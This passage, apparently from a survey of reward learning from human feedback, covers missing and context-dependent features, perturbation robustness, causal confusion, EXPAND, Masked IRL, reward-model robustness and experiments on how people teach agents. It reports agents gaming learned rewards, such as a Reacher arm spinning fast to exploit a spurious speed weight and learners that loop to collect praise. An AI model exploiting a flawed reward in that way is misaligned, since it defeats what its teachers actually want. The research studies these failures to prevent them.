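### When the agent lacks the feature

No method can find the right K if the feature the teacher is judging isn't part of the agent's state. In the earlier example, the robot has no feature for tilt, so the teacher might press "good" five times and "bad" five times in what the robot represents as the same state. Every hypothesis about the cup, the table and the lamp then explains her presses equally badly. An agent that estimates her reliability would conclude that her labels are no better than coin tosses, even if she never made a mistake.

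Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give a robot a way to notice such a gap when a person physically pushes its arm to correct it. The robot looks at how the push changed the features it knows about, and calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on them. Its confidence in its features is proportional to

1 / (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²).

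If the person pushed about as hard as the known features required, those features explain the push well. If she pushed much harder, she was probably trying to change something else. When the robot's confidence falls below a threshold, it asks her to teach it a new feature.

She does this with feature traces. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, she moves its arm from above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, to a place where it no longer matters. She doesn't have to give any numbers, because the method assumes only that the feature gets weaker along the way, so every earlier position should have at least as high a value as every later one. A trace with 31 positions, about the average in the experiments, gives 465 pairs of positions to compare. A neural network learns a feature that fits these comparisons, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it.

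In tests, experts taught a real robot arm six features. For simple ones, such as height above the table, four traces were enough. The researchers then left one relevant feature out of the robot's state and used traces to teach the robot that feature. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those of a neural network that learned from demonstrations of the whole task. The state also included whether a coffee cup was upright, which had no effect on the true reward, so the robot had to learn to ignore it.

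Twelve people who were new to the method taught three features in a simulator. On average, their features were less accurate than the experts', though not significantly, and much more accurate than untrained ones. When one feature was missing, the robot still learned better rewards from the novices' traces than the comparison method learned from expert demonstrations. When novices had taught all the features, the robot's rewards were not reliably better. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, in which people had to move a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, and note that the comparison method had expert data from the real robot.

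Even a feature trace leaves some uncertainty about what it refers to. As the arm moves away from the laptop, its joints move and its hand may turn, and any of these changes could be the feature. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientations together because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. They therefore trained each feature on only positions or only orientations, so they had already chosen part of K by hand.

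A missing feature would be harder to detect from button presses than from pushes. A push has a direction and a strength, and the robot can compare both with what its features predict. A run of inconsistent presses could mean that a feature is missing, but it could also mean that the teacher is slow or careless, or has raised her standards.

### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose the teacher wants the robot to take slow steps near the table and quick steps away from it. If she labels each combination of speed and distance once, she approves of two and disapproves of the other two. Speed alone or distance alone predicts only half her labels correctly, which is no better than chance. A robot that evaluates one feature at a time will therefore treat both as irrelevant.

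A weighted sum of the two features can't score both approved combinations above zero and the other two below it. Suppose the robot scores each step as w₀, plus w₁ if the robot is near the table, plus w₂ if the step is slow. The approved combinations then score w₀ + w₁ + w₂ and w₀, while the other two score w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂. Both pairs add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, but the approved pair's total would have to be positive and the other pair's negative.

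This is a problem for methods that add up a separate value for each feature, as Peng and colleagues' method does. It isn't an objection to feature-subset rewards in general, because g can be any function of the features in K. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't divide up by feature. Someone might prefer a football to a basketball without preferring any particular colour, size or bounciness in balls.

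A designer can solve the problem by making each combination a feature of its own. In the game that Sumers and colleagues used, an object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was. Their model could learn this because it had a separate weight for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape. With more features, the number of weights grows quickly. Ten features with two values each would need 1,024 weights, as many as there are full states. Bobu and colleagues describe an earlier method that builds combinations only as needed, but it depends on a hand-made list of simple features and doesn't suit continuous states.

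Allowing combinations also makes it harder to identify K. In the earlier example, the robot gave "upright" a probability of 0.89 after three rewards. If it also considers "upright and lamp on", with the same starting odds as the others, that hypothesis predicts all three labels too, and each of the two then has a probability of about 0.47. Repeating those three judgements can't show the robot whether the teacher would still approve with the lamp off, because the lamp was on every time she pressed.

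## Whether a feature-subset reward survives perturbations

A robot that has only seen the lamp on can't tell whether the lamp matters to its teacher. Whether the learned reward still holds after a change, called a perturbation, depends on what changed. Switching off the lamp changes a feature outside K. Waxing the floor changes how the environment responds to actions, because a quick step is now more likely to topple the cup. A teacher who presses the wrong button corrupts the feedback but doesn't change the task.

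### What the definition guarantees

Suppose the reward is R(s) = g(s_K), and state s′ differs from s only in features outside K. Then s′_K = s_K, so

R(s′) = g(s′_K) = g(s_K) = R(s).

This holds however many features outside K change, however much they change, and whatever form g takes. The return over a whole episode is also unchanged if the features in K stay the same in every state along the way.

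The same argument applies to the robot's own estimate of the reward. If its model takes only the features in K as input, switching off the lamp can't change its predictions. This doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a model that predicts 0 for every state would also pass any test of this kind.

### The same reward with a different best policy

The best policy has no such guarantee. Suppose the reward is +10 for reaching the counter with the cup upright and 0 otherwise. K then contains the robot's floor square and whether the cup is upright, but not the position of the table. The robot stands where two routes to the counter divide. The direct route takes six steps and the other takes eight. Someone then pushes the table across the direct route, two steps ahead of the robot. If the robot still takes the direct route, it has to come back and go round, and it arrives on the twelfth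 step. At γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

| Position of the table | Start on the direct route | Start on the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the path | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Across the path | 3.1 | 4.8 |

An upright cup on the counter is still worth 10, but the best first step has changed, because the table affects where the robot's steps lead.

The best policy does survive if the changed feature has no effect on the features that matter. Let M be a set of features that includes K, and suppose the probabilities of their next values depend only on their current values and the action. Value iteration, the planning method used in VI-TAMER, can start with a value of 0 for every state, so the initial state values don't depend on anything outside M. Each update combines rewards and next-state values that depend only on features in M, so the new state values and the choice of best action also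 depend only on those features. The lamp is outside M if the robot walks equally well in the dark, but it belongs in M if the robot stumbles more often without light, even though the teacher doesn't care about the lamp.

In the example at the start, a quick step with a full cup had an expected reward of −1. If waxing the floor raises the probability of toppling the cup from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected reward falls to −5, although the reward for each outcome stays the same. A robot that has learned rewards for outcomes can plan again once it knows the new probabilities, but one that has learned labels for actions, as TAMER does, will still predict approval for quick steps because the teacher approved of them on a dry floor. Similarly, when Knox and Stone blocked the best path through their maze, none of the agents trained with a discount factor of 0 found another way to the water.

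A wrong press can change what the robot concludes about K, even though the teacher still wants the same thing. In the earlier example with three rewards, the robot gave "upright" a probability of 0.89 after the teacher pressed "bad" at a fallen cup. If she had pressed "good" by mistake, the same calculation would have given "lamp on" 0.82 and "upright" only 0.09. Later presses can correct the mistake, as they can in Advise, but only if they come from states where the two hypotheses predict different presses.

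### When the cup and the lamp always go together

Suppose that throughout training the lamp was on whenever the cup was upright and off whenever the cup had fallen. The robot could then learn a reward based on the cup or one based on the lamp, and either would fit every press.

| State | Teacher's view | Reward for the cup | Reward for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, lamp on (in training) | good | good | good |
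| Fallen, lamp off (in training) | bad | bad | bad |
| Upright, lamp off (new) | good | good | bad |
| Fallen, lamp on (new) | bad | bad | good |

If the robot has learned a reward that depends only on the lamp, switching the lamp off reverses its rating of an upright cup. A model that divides the credit equally between the two features would score both new states 0, rating neither as good or bad.

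The usual way to check a learned model is to hold back some of the data and test the model's predictions on it. Here that check would miss the error, because the held-back presses would come from the same two situations and the reward for the lamp would predict all of them correctly.

Bobu and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity when a person shows a robot how to keep a cup away from a laptop. After one demonstration, the robot could also conclude that she wants the cup upright or that she likes curved movements.

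### Causal confusion in reward learning

Causal confusion occurs when a model comes to depend on features that merely accompany the ones that matter. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The reward was correct during training, so the confusion was in what the agents learned to do.

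In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that learned rewards can suffer from the same problem in several simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm.

The researchers knew the true reward for each task. They made 324 recordings of behaviour by mixing a trained policy with different amounts of random action. A program then used the true reward to pick the better recording in each of the 52,326 pairs. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and an agent trained on that reward for a million steps. The table compares this agent's success with that of an agent trained on the true reward.

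| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked over 90% of new pairs correctly, but agents that maximised them often failed. The learned reward gave the worse policies higher scores than the better ones, so poor training can't explain the failures. In Reacher, the agent that usually missed the target scored 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the agent that usually reached it.

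The Reacher arm had learned to fold up and spin. The true reward doesn't depend on joint speed, but in the training data higher speed was correlated with slightly higher reward. The network therefore gave speed a small positive weight, and the agent learned to spin very fast, which took it into states that the training data didn't cover. The agent itself can therefore cause the perturbation, since an agent that maximises a slightly wrong reward will tend to seek out states where the error raises its reward most.

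Feeding failed for a different reason. Most of the training data showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, and the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a smaller distance to the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The spoon's position belongs in K, so an agent can find the right features and still fail by learning the wrong g. Removing irrelevant features from the input greatly improved performance in Reacher but didn't help in Feeding, where the main error concerned a relevant feature.

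Errors in the feedback made the confusion worse. One simulated person chose between recordings with some randomness and picked the wrong one in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. The reward learned from these choices was at least as accurate on test pairs as one learned from perfect choices, but it led to far worse policies. Adding more comparisons from this person seemed to do further harm.

Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the robot in the Feeding task. Success with the learned reward fell from 97.3 per cent to 4.0 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent with the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without seeing the food. The robot therefore had enough information to do the task, but not enough to learn the reward for it. The same is true of the tray robot with no feature for tilt.

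These experiments leave out the timing problems of a live teacher, because a program made every choice by comparing two complete recordings. They show that a high score on held-out data is weak evidence that a reward will survive perturbations. The researchers also tried a penalty for straying from the training data as a safeguard, but it made performance worse.

### EXPAND: altering what the teacher did not mark

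If the training data never separates the cup from the lamp, a designer can create examples that do. Peng and colleagues' swaps did this for pairs of items. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do it for judgements of an agent's actions. Their method, EXPAND (Explanation Augmented Feedback), works as follows:

1. After every few episodes, the trainer watches a recording of the agent's recent play.
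2. She labels actions "good" or "bad" and marks the objects that matter with boxes. Object-tracking software suggests boxes and follows them from frame to frame.
3. The system makes five copies of each labelled screen and blurs everything outside the boxes, using a different blur for each copy.
4. The agent learns from the game's reward, the labels and the blurred copies.

The agent has a network that estimates the action value Q(s, a). When the trainer labels an action "good", the loss is the highest action value in that state minus the labelled action's value, so it is zero once the labelled action has the highest value. When she labels the agent's preferred action "bad", the loss pushes that action's value down until it is at least 0.05 below the next highest. A label is therefore direct advice about which action is right, as in Advise, and doesn't depend on what the agent usually does.

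The agent applies these losses to the blurred copies as well as the original. A further loss penalises any difference between their action values:

loss = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)| over all actions a and copies i,

where fᵢ(s) is the i-th blurred copy. For example, if a slow step has a value of 6 on the original screen and values of 4 and 5 on two copies, the differences are 2 and 1, and the average is 1.5. The agent reduces the loss by learning to give the action the same value whether or not it can see the background.

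This requires more than the invariance result provides. Under that result, rewards stay the same but action values can change, as they did when the table blocked the path. If the tray robot's teacher marked only the cup because it was all she cared about, this training would teach the robot to value a step the same whether the path was clear or blocked, so she would need to mark the table too. EXPAND's trainers are therefore marking what matters for the decision, which can include more than what matters for the reward.

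Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on five tasks. In Pixel-Taxi, a taxi on a grid has to collect the right passenger from several coloured dots and deliver it to a destination. The other four were the Atari games Pong, Asterix and Enduro (a driving game), and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In the main experiment, previously trained agents supplied the labels and hand-written programs marked the relevant objects.

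In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND learned a nearly optimal policy with 35 per cent less experience and feedback. In Enduro, it consistently scored over 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same algorithm without boxes. Blurring the whole screen or cropping it at random gave no benefit and made learning worse in some tasks, so the gain seems to come from knowing which parts of the screen to alter.

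In a small test, three graduate students trained agents in Enduro for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes and 2,405 without, so marking objects took little extra time. The agents learned significantly better with the boxes, though each method had only three runs. EXPAND credited each label and its boxes to frames from 2 to 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout that window. If the teacher praised the robot for steadying the cup and it had reached the table by the time she pressed, a window like this could attach the right objects to the wrong moment.

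The experiments measured how fast agents learned the ordinary games. They are good evidence that altering irrelevant regions helps agents learn more from the same amount of feedback, but only indirect evidence that the agents would perform well against an unfamiliar background.

### Masked IRL: altering features that an instruction leaves out

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty to the reward itself. A robot trained this way can ignore the table when evaluating an outcome and still plan a route around it.

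IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a reward from demonstrations. Here the person also gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot's state consists of 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of nearby objects and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 are relevant. The training then adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward r:

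loss = Σ |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|, summed over the irrelevant numbers j.

The penalty tolerates mistakes in the mask better than setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. If the language model wrongly left out the laptop's position, setting it to zero would prevent the reward from ever depending on it. The penalty only discourages this dependence, so clear evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake. In simulation, both methods worked well with perfect masks, but setting numbers to zero worked poorly with the language model's masks, while the penalty still worked well.

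The simulated robot handed over a coffee mug according to one of 242 possible preferences, such as staying close to the table and away from the laptop. Masked IRL did up to 15 per cent better than a method that used the instruction but no masks, which needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it.

Hwang and colleagues also tested perturbations directly. Using demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm, they added random noise to the irrelevant numbers and measured how much the learned reward varied. It varied less with Masked IRL than with the other methods. When they chose the best available movement according to each learned reward, the loss in true reward was 44.8 per cent smaller with the language model's masks than without masks.

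A mask can include irrelevant numbers or miss relevant ones, and missing relevant ones is more harmful. With clear instructions, the language model found all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of those it marked were irrelevant. These extras leave the reward free to depend on something that doesn't matter, as it would be without a mask. When the instruction was only "Stay away", a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person wanted to avoid. This made the masks more precise, but they missed about 12 per cent of the relevant numbers. The training then penalised the reward for depending on something the person cared about.

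### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use similar methods to make reward models more reliable. A reward model scores a language model's responses and usually learns from comparisons between pairs of them. If the better responses tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the true reward depends only on the question and on certain attributes of the response, such as whether it is factual and relevant. In the terms used here, this is a feature-subset reward. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to create two types of training example:

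- It rewrites a response to make one relevant attribute better or worse, and labels the better version as the winner.
- It puts two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the question, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect the score.

If the two responses in a tie have scores that differ by Δ, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

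The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training on ties alone wouldn't be enough, since a model that gave every response the same score would fit them perfectly. The model learns from the rewritten responses which differences should count.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, the best version of Crome was 87.8 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 82.5 per cent for an earlier method called RRM. Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's inputs while preserving their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8 per cent from the unaltered test, compared with 21.5 per cent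 for RRM. Some versions of Crome also did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary conversation.

The researchers tried to teach the model to ignore style by labelling a response and its paraphrase as a tie, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content too. Similarly, someone switching off the tray robot's lamp might knock the cup. Training by perturbation works only if the perturbation does not change K.

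Later work measures the problem and tries to avoid it without a list of features to ignore. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the losing response fixed and neutralises the formatting, length or tone of the winning one. It then measures how much the score gap changes and whether the losing response now scores higher. If the winner led by 2 points before the edit and trails by 0.5 after it, the gap has changed by 2.5 and the preference has flipped. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) perturbs the length of responses and the amount of flattery in them, and reports that its method is more robust than two others that are given the attribute to ignore in advance.

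All these reward models learn from judgements of whole responses, so training them doesn't require working out which moment a reward refers to. Their results are evidence about separating relevant features from irrelevant ones, but not about the delay or meaning of a human teacher's real-time rewards.

### Features that matter later

Teaching an agent to ignore a feature can also do harm, because the feature may matter in situations that didn't come up in training. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that can safely pass over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one.

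For instance, suppose the reward is

R = −(heat × nearness),

where both features range from 0 to 1. While the stove is cold, R is 0 at every distance. A teacher who has only seen the robot near a cold stove gives it no reason to think that distance matters, and she may well leave the stove out when she marks what is relevant. A masking penalty would then strengthen the mistake. When the stove is fully hot, passing right over it has a reward of −1, but the robot has learned to ignore its distance from the stove.

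The invariance result still holds in this example, because K contained heat and nearness all along. Moving the robot around a cold stove can't reveal that K contains both, nor can heating a stove the robot never approaches. The robot needs feedback as both features vary together.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues separate what a person values from how much each feature matters in a given context. For each feature, the robot learns an adjusted version that takes the rest of the state into account. For example, when a stove is cold, the adjusted distance from it should be the same everywhere. To learn this, the robot shows the person two states and asks which better respects a particular feature. If one state has a full cup near a laptop and the other has an empty cup, she would choose the empty cup for "distance from the laptop". If the stove is off in both, she can answer that they respect "distance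 from the stove" equally.

The robot then learns how the person weighs the adjusted features against each other. In tests with simulated people, it needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as methods that learned the effects of context indirectly. With five to ten such questions, its rewards were up to 15 per cent more accurate. Twelve in-person participants could also teach it their own preferences about context.

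This approach lets a feature be irrelevant in one context and important in another, which a single fixed mask can't do. But it works only if the robot's state includes the stove's heat and at least some of the questions show the stove hot. In the tray example, the lamp might be irrelevant for months, until someone is asleep beside it one evening.

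## Experiments that separate the views

All five views predict that a teacher will press "good" the first time the tray robot takes a slow step beside the table. Their predictions differ in less ordinary cases, such as a robot that can collect praise by walking in circles, or one that has already taken the same slow step fifty times. Several teams have tested such cases, mostly by asking people to train a cartoon dog.

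### Do teachers expect their rewards to be added up?

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two models of how a teacher might expect a learner to treat her feedback. A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as an ordinary reward, so it chooses the action with the highest return. An action-feedback learner treats feedback as a comment on whether the last action was right, so it chooses the action with the best feedback and ignores what comes later.

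The reward-maximising learner and the action-feedback learner can end up with different policies only if the former gives enough weight to future reward and the feedback contains a positive circuit. A teacher therefore needs to avoid creating a positive circuit only when they expect a reward-maximising learner.

The researchers asked 39 people on Mechanical Turk to train dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. The path and garden together covered a grid of nine tiles. In each of 24 trials, a dog walked from one tile to the next, and the participant responded on a continuous scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The trials covered every possible move, so the researchers could add up what each participant would give a dog for any route.

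On the most important route, which has six steps, the dog goes up the path twice and right once, then cuts back through the garden by going down twice and left once. Responses to each step were on a scale from −1 to +1. Their total over the six steps averaged +1.20 and was above zero for 36 of the 39 participants. A reward-maximising dog could do better by circling through the garden forever than by going into the house. Only one participant's feedback looked suited to such a dog.

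Perhaps the participants thought that dogs don't look ahead. The researchers checked by asking whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, or nothing at all, and 92 per cent said it would prefer the scoldings and praises. If a scolding is worth −0.5 and praise +0.5, this answer implies that

−0.5(1 + γ) + 0.5(γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) > 0.

This simplifies to γ² + γ⁴ > 1, which holds only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.79. Most participants apparently believed that dogs care about later praise, but still gave rewards that such a dog could exploit.

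This first experiment has a weakness, because participants saw a different dog in each trial. No dog could have collected the rewards around the loop, so participants had little reason to think about that possibility. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. They expected a bonus if the dog did well on its own afterwards. The dog followed a script. It moved at random for two days, improved over the next three, made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. The responses to the loop now added up to +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 totals were above zero.

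Most people therefore don't give rewards that a learner could safely add up, which counts against the first view. The reason is less clear, because a teacher might expect the dog to add up her rewards but not notice the loop until the dog exploited it, and the scripted dog walked the loop only once, at the end. In Knox and Stone's frog maze, most trainers created a positive circuit even though many of the agents did add up rewards.

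The experiments also can't show that teachers mean their rewards as messages. An action-feedback learner behaves like a reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of 0, so TAMER and Advise both count as action-feedback learners. The results support the second and fourth views equally. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) draw the stronger conclusion in the title of a later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues for a similar position on theoretical grounds. It concludes that the logic of teaching by reward and punishment favours learners with special mechanisms for feedback from other people.

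*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence of communication. If punishment works only as an incentive, a harmless punishment should have no effect. Participants expected a harmless punishment with a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They also expected people to learn more from a punishment when its message was easy to work out. But these were punishments between people, and a teacher may not expect a robot to infer what she meant.

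A better test would use a dog that learns. The researchers could tell half the teachers that the dog adds up its treats, and the other half that it takes each treat as feedback on its last step. In each group, the dog would learn as described. If the first group stopped rewarding the loop once the dog began to exploit it, that would show that people can teach a reward-maximising learner, even though they don't by default. If the loops remained, designers would have a strong reason not to build learners that add up human reward in tasks that end.

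### Does the same step keep earning the same reward?

The eight-day experiment is also evidence about the third view, that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. By the seventh day the dog always took the correct step, so a correct step had an advantage of 0 and a mistake had a negative advantage. Rewards for correct steps fell as the dog improved, as the third view predicts, but they never reached zero. On the eighth day, no step in the loop could have had a positive advantage over the dog's perfect behaviour, and rewards that exactly matched the advantages would have added up to less than zero. The rewards people gave added up to +0.67 on average.

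The participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability closely followed how often it chose the best action, with an average correlation of 0.93. So they knew how good it had become, and they kept praising it, though less than before.

People might also praise less over time because they are tired. MacGlashan and colleagues ruled this out by comparing people who had given the same amount of feedback to dogs with different histories. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers gave feedback on every step with a slider that ran from −50 to +50.

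Each dog made the trip three times. The dogs differed only in their first two trips, and on the last trip every dog took an "alright" route that avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. Before training, each worker also learned whether the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and saw examples of each. The table shows the responses to the first step of the last trip, along with what we would expect if people gave exact advantages.

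| Condition | First two trips | Expected sign | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Straight through the green | positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | Same longer route | zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Shortest allowed route | negative | −10.8 | −18 |

Only the improving condition brought mostly positive responses, and it differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01). This difference is hard to explain with a fixed H(s, a), because the step and the place were the same in all three conditions.

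The steady condition fits the third view less well. A dog that always takes the same route is doing as well as usual, so the advantage of its first step is 0, but workers punished it at least as much as a dog that had got worse. They seem instead to have compared its route with the one they wanted, and Arumugam and colleagues described their own trainers' feedback in much the same way. Workers may have made an exception for a dog that had just improved, either because they judged it by a lower standard or because they wanted to encourage it. The steady dog had also ignored two rounds of feedback, which may have irritated the workers.

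The study therefore shows that feedback depends on the learner's history, but not that it equals the advantage. It measured only one step after two earlier trips, so it can't show how a teacher's standard changes over a long session.

### When the feedback does not match the algorithm

If people's feedback fits none of the views exactly, designers need to know how much harm a wrong assumption does. MacGlashan and colleagues simulated this in an 8-by-5 grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge, but the six squares directly between them were out of bounds, so it had to go around. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback:

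- Task feedback was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden square and 0 for anything else.
- Action feedback was the same, except that each move that matched a best route also earned +1.
- Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each action under the agent's current policy.

One experiment tested Q-learning, which adds up rewards; a simplified TAMER; and COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage. Each combination ran 99 times, with attempts capped at 1,000 steps.

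| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned fastest | could fail to learn | poor without an eligibility trace, reasonable with one |
| Action | performed badly | best | slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement | still doing badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | no progress in 100 attempts in 29% of runs | best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Q-learning failed with action feedback because the extra praise created positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn positive total reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, alternating forever between a step that earned +1 and a step back that earned 0 was worth about 50, while finishing was worth at most 6. TAMER had trouble with task feedback because it ignores future rewards, and nearly every step on the way to the goal earned 0.

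Q-learning's trouble with improvement feedback has a different cause. Adding up advantages would be harmless if they all came from one fixed policy. On average, the advantage of a step equals R + γV(s′) − V(s), so over two steps the discounted total is

(r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)) + γ(r₂ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₃) − V(s₁).

The two terms with V(s₂) cancel, and by the end of the task the sum is the ordinary return minus the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every route, so subtracting it doesn't change which route is best. But V changes whenever the agent's policy changes, and Q-learning then combines advantages calculated with different versions of V. This Q-learning agent also always took the action it rated highest, so, as with Deep COACH, exact advantages might not correct its mistakes.

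A second simulation suggests that a mismatch doesn't always harm learning as much. In Shah and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid, Q-learning and their own variant of COACH did well with ordinary reward, with constant praise for correct actions and with exact advantages. TAMER did well only with constant praise. Q-learning's success with praise seems to contradict MacGlashan and colleagues. However, Shah and colleagues again assume endless praise in their explanation, whereas in MacGlashan's grid the praise stopped at the goal. How a task ends may therefore matter as much as the kind of feedback.

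TAMER's results with advantage feedback are also uncertain. The action with the highest advantage is always the best one available if the agent behaves the same way afterwards, so Shah and colleagues reason that TAMER should choose well if it can keep up with the changing feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues may not have tested it fairly, because the update they print for TAMER adds each signal to a running total for the action. TAMER normally moves a prediction towards the signal, and they blamed this feature when TAMER forgot what it had learned on the TurtleBot.

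Neither simulation shows which kind of feedback people give. The TurtleBot and Minecraft comparisons used real trainers, but all of them were the papers' own authors. A fairer comparison would assign newcomers at random to Q-learning, TAMER or COACH without telling them which they had. Once a trainer's praise had tapered off, the agent could make a new kind of mistake and then correct it. A tired trainer would hardly react, but one who judged the agent against its usual behaviour would punish the mistake and praise the correction. A trainer who compared every step with a fixed target would punish the mistake as much on the last day as on the first.

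### Where the signal should enter the learner

An agent that also has a programmed reward can add human reward to it, treat human reward as an estimate of an action's long-term value, or use human reward only to influence which action it takes. These options correspond roughly to different views of what human reward means. Knox and Stone compared eight such methods in Mountain Car.

The researchers started with two models of human reward, Ĥ, which TAMER agents had learned earlier from two different people. Among the models from 19 trainers, one was typical and the other was the best. The new agent learned with SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates action values from the agent's own experience. Its programmed reward was −1 for each time step until the car reached the top of the hill. The researchers ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run. The table compares each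 method's total programmed reward over a run with that of SARSA(λ) alone.

| Method | Use of the predicted human reward Ĥ | Total reward compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add it to the programmed reward, with a fading weight | better |
| 2 | Add it to the features that describe the state and action | worse |
| 3 | Use it to set the initial action values | little or no better |
| 4 | Add it permanently to the action values | better with low initial values |
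| 5 | Offer TAMER's choice as an extra action | better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
| 6 | Add it to the action values only when choosing, with a fading weight | best |
| 7 | Let TAMER choose some actions, less and less often | second best |
| 8 | Reward moves to states with a higher best Ĥ | little effect |

Methods 6 and 7 are action biasing and control sharing, which Griffith and colleagues later compared with Advise. Both leave the agent's learning rule unchanged. If Ĥ favours a slow step, the agent tries more slow steps but still evaluates them by the programmed reward. With method 1, the agent's estimates also include the predicted human reward, and the agent has to revise them as that reward fades.

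Influencing the choice of action therefore worked better than altering the reward, but not by every measure. Method 1 also improved on SARSA(λ), and when the initial action values were high, it was the only method that consistently led to better performance in the last 100 episodes. With the best trainer's model, though, only methods 6 and 7 earned more over the whole run than an agent that followed Ĥ alone.

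The failures in Mountain Car described under the first view occurred when human reward was the only reward. Method 1, which succeeded, differs in two ways. First, the agent still loses 1 at every step, and Ĥ never exceeds 1, so with a weight of 1 or less no loop can have a positive total. Second, the weight shrinks by 2 per cent after each episode, to about 13 per cent of its initial value after 100 episodes, so human reward could guide early learning without determining the agent's final behaviour.

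Whether the signal's influence fades may matter as much as where the signal enters. The influence faded in methods 1, 6 and 7, but not in the four worst methods. Method 4 resembles method 6, but its influence is permanent and also affects what the agent learns, so either difference could explain the gap between their results. The initial values mattered too. If every value starts high, trying an action can only lower its estimate, so an agent that follows the trainer's advice soon rates the recommended actions below the ones it hasn't tried.

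Even if methods 6 and 7 clearly performed best, that would show only how to make the best use of the signal, not what the trainer meant by it. The 19 trainers may also have adapted to the TAMER agents they were teaching. To test whether this explains the result, researchers could collect rewards from people who had trained different kinds of agent, including ones that plan ahead, and run methods 1, 4 and 6 on each set with the same fading schedule. If altering the reward worked best for people who had taught planning agents, the right place to use the signal would depend on what trainers had learned to expect. If using the signal to influence action choice worked best for every group, designers could safely do so without knowing the trainer's history.

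### The whole state or part of it

The first dog experiment provides some evidence for the fifth view, although Ho and colleagues were not looking for it. When they grouped participants by their patterns of feedback, they found two large groups of 17. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for being in the garden.

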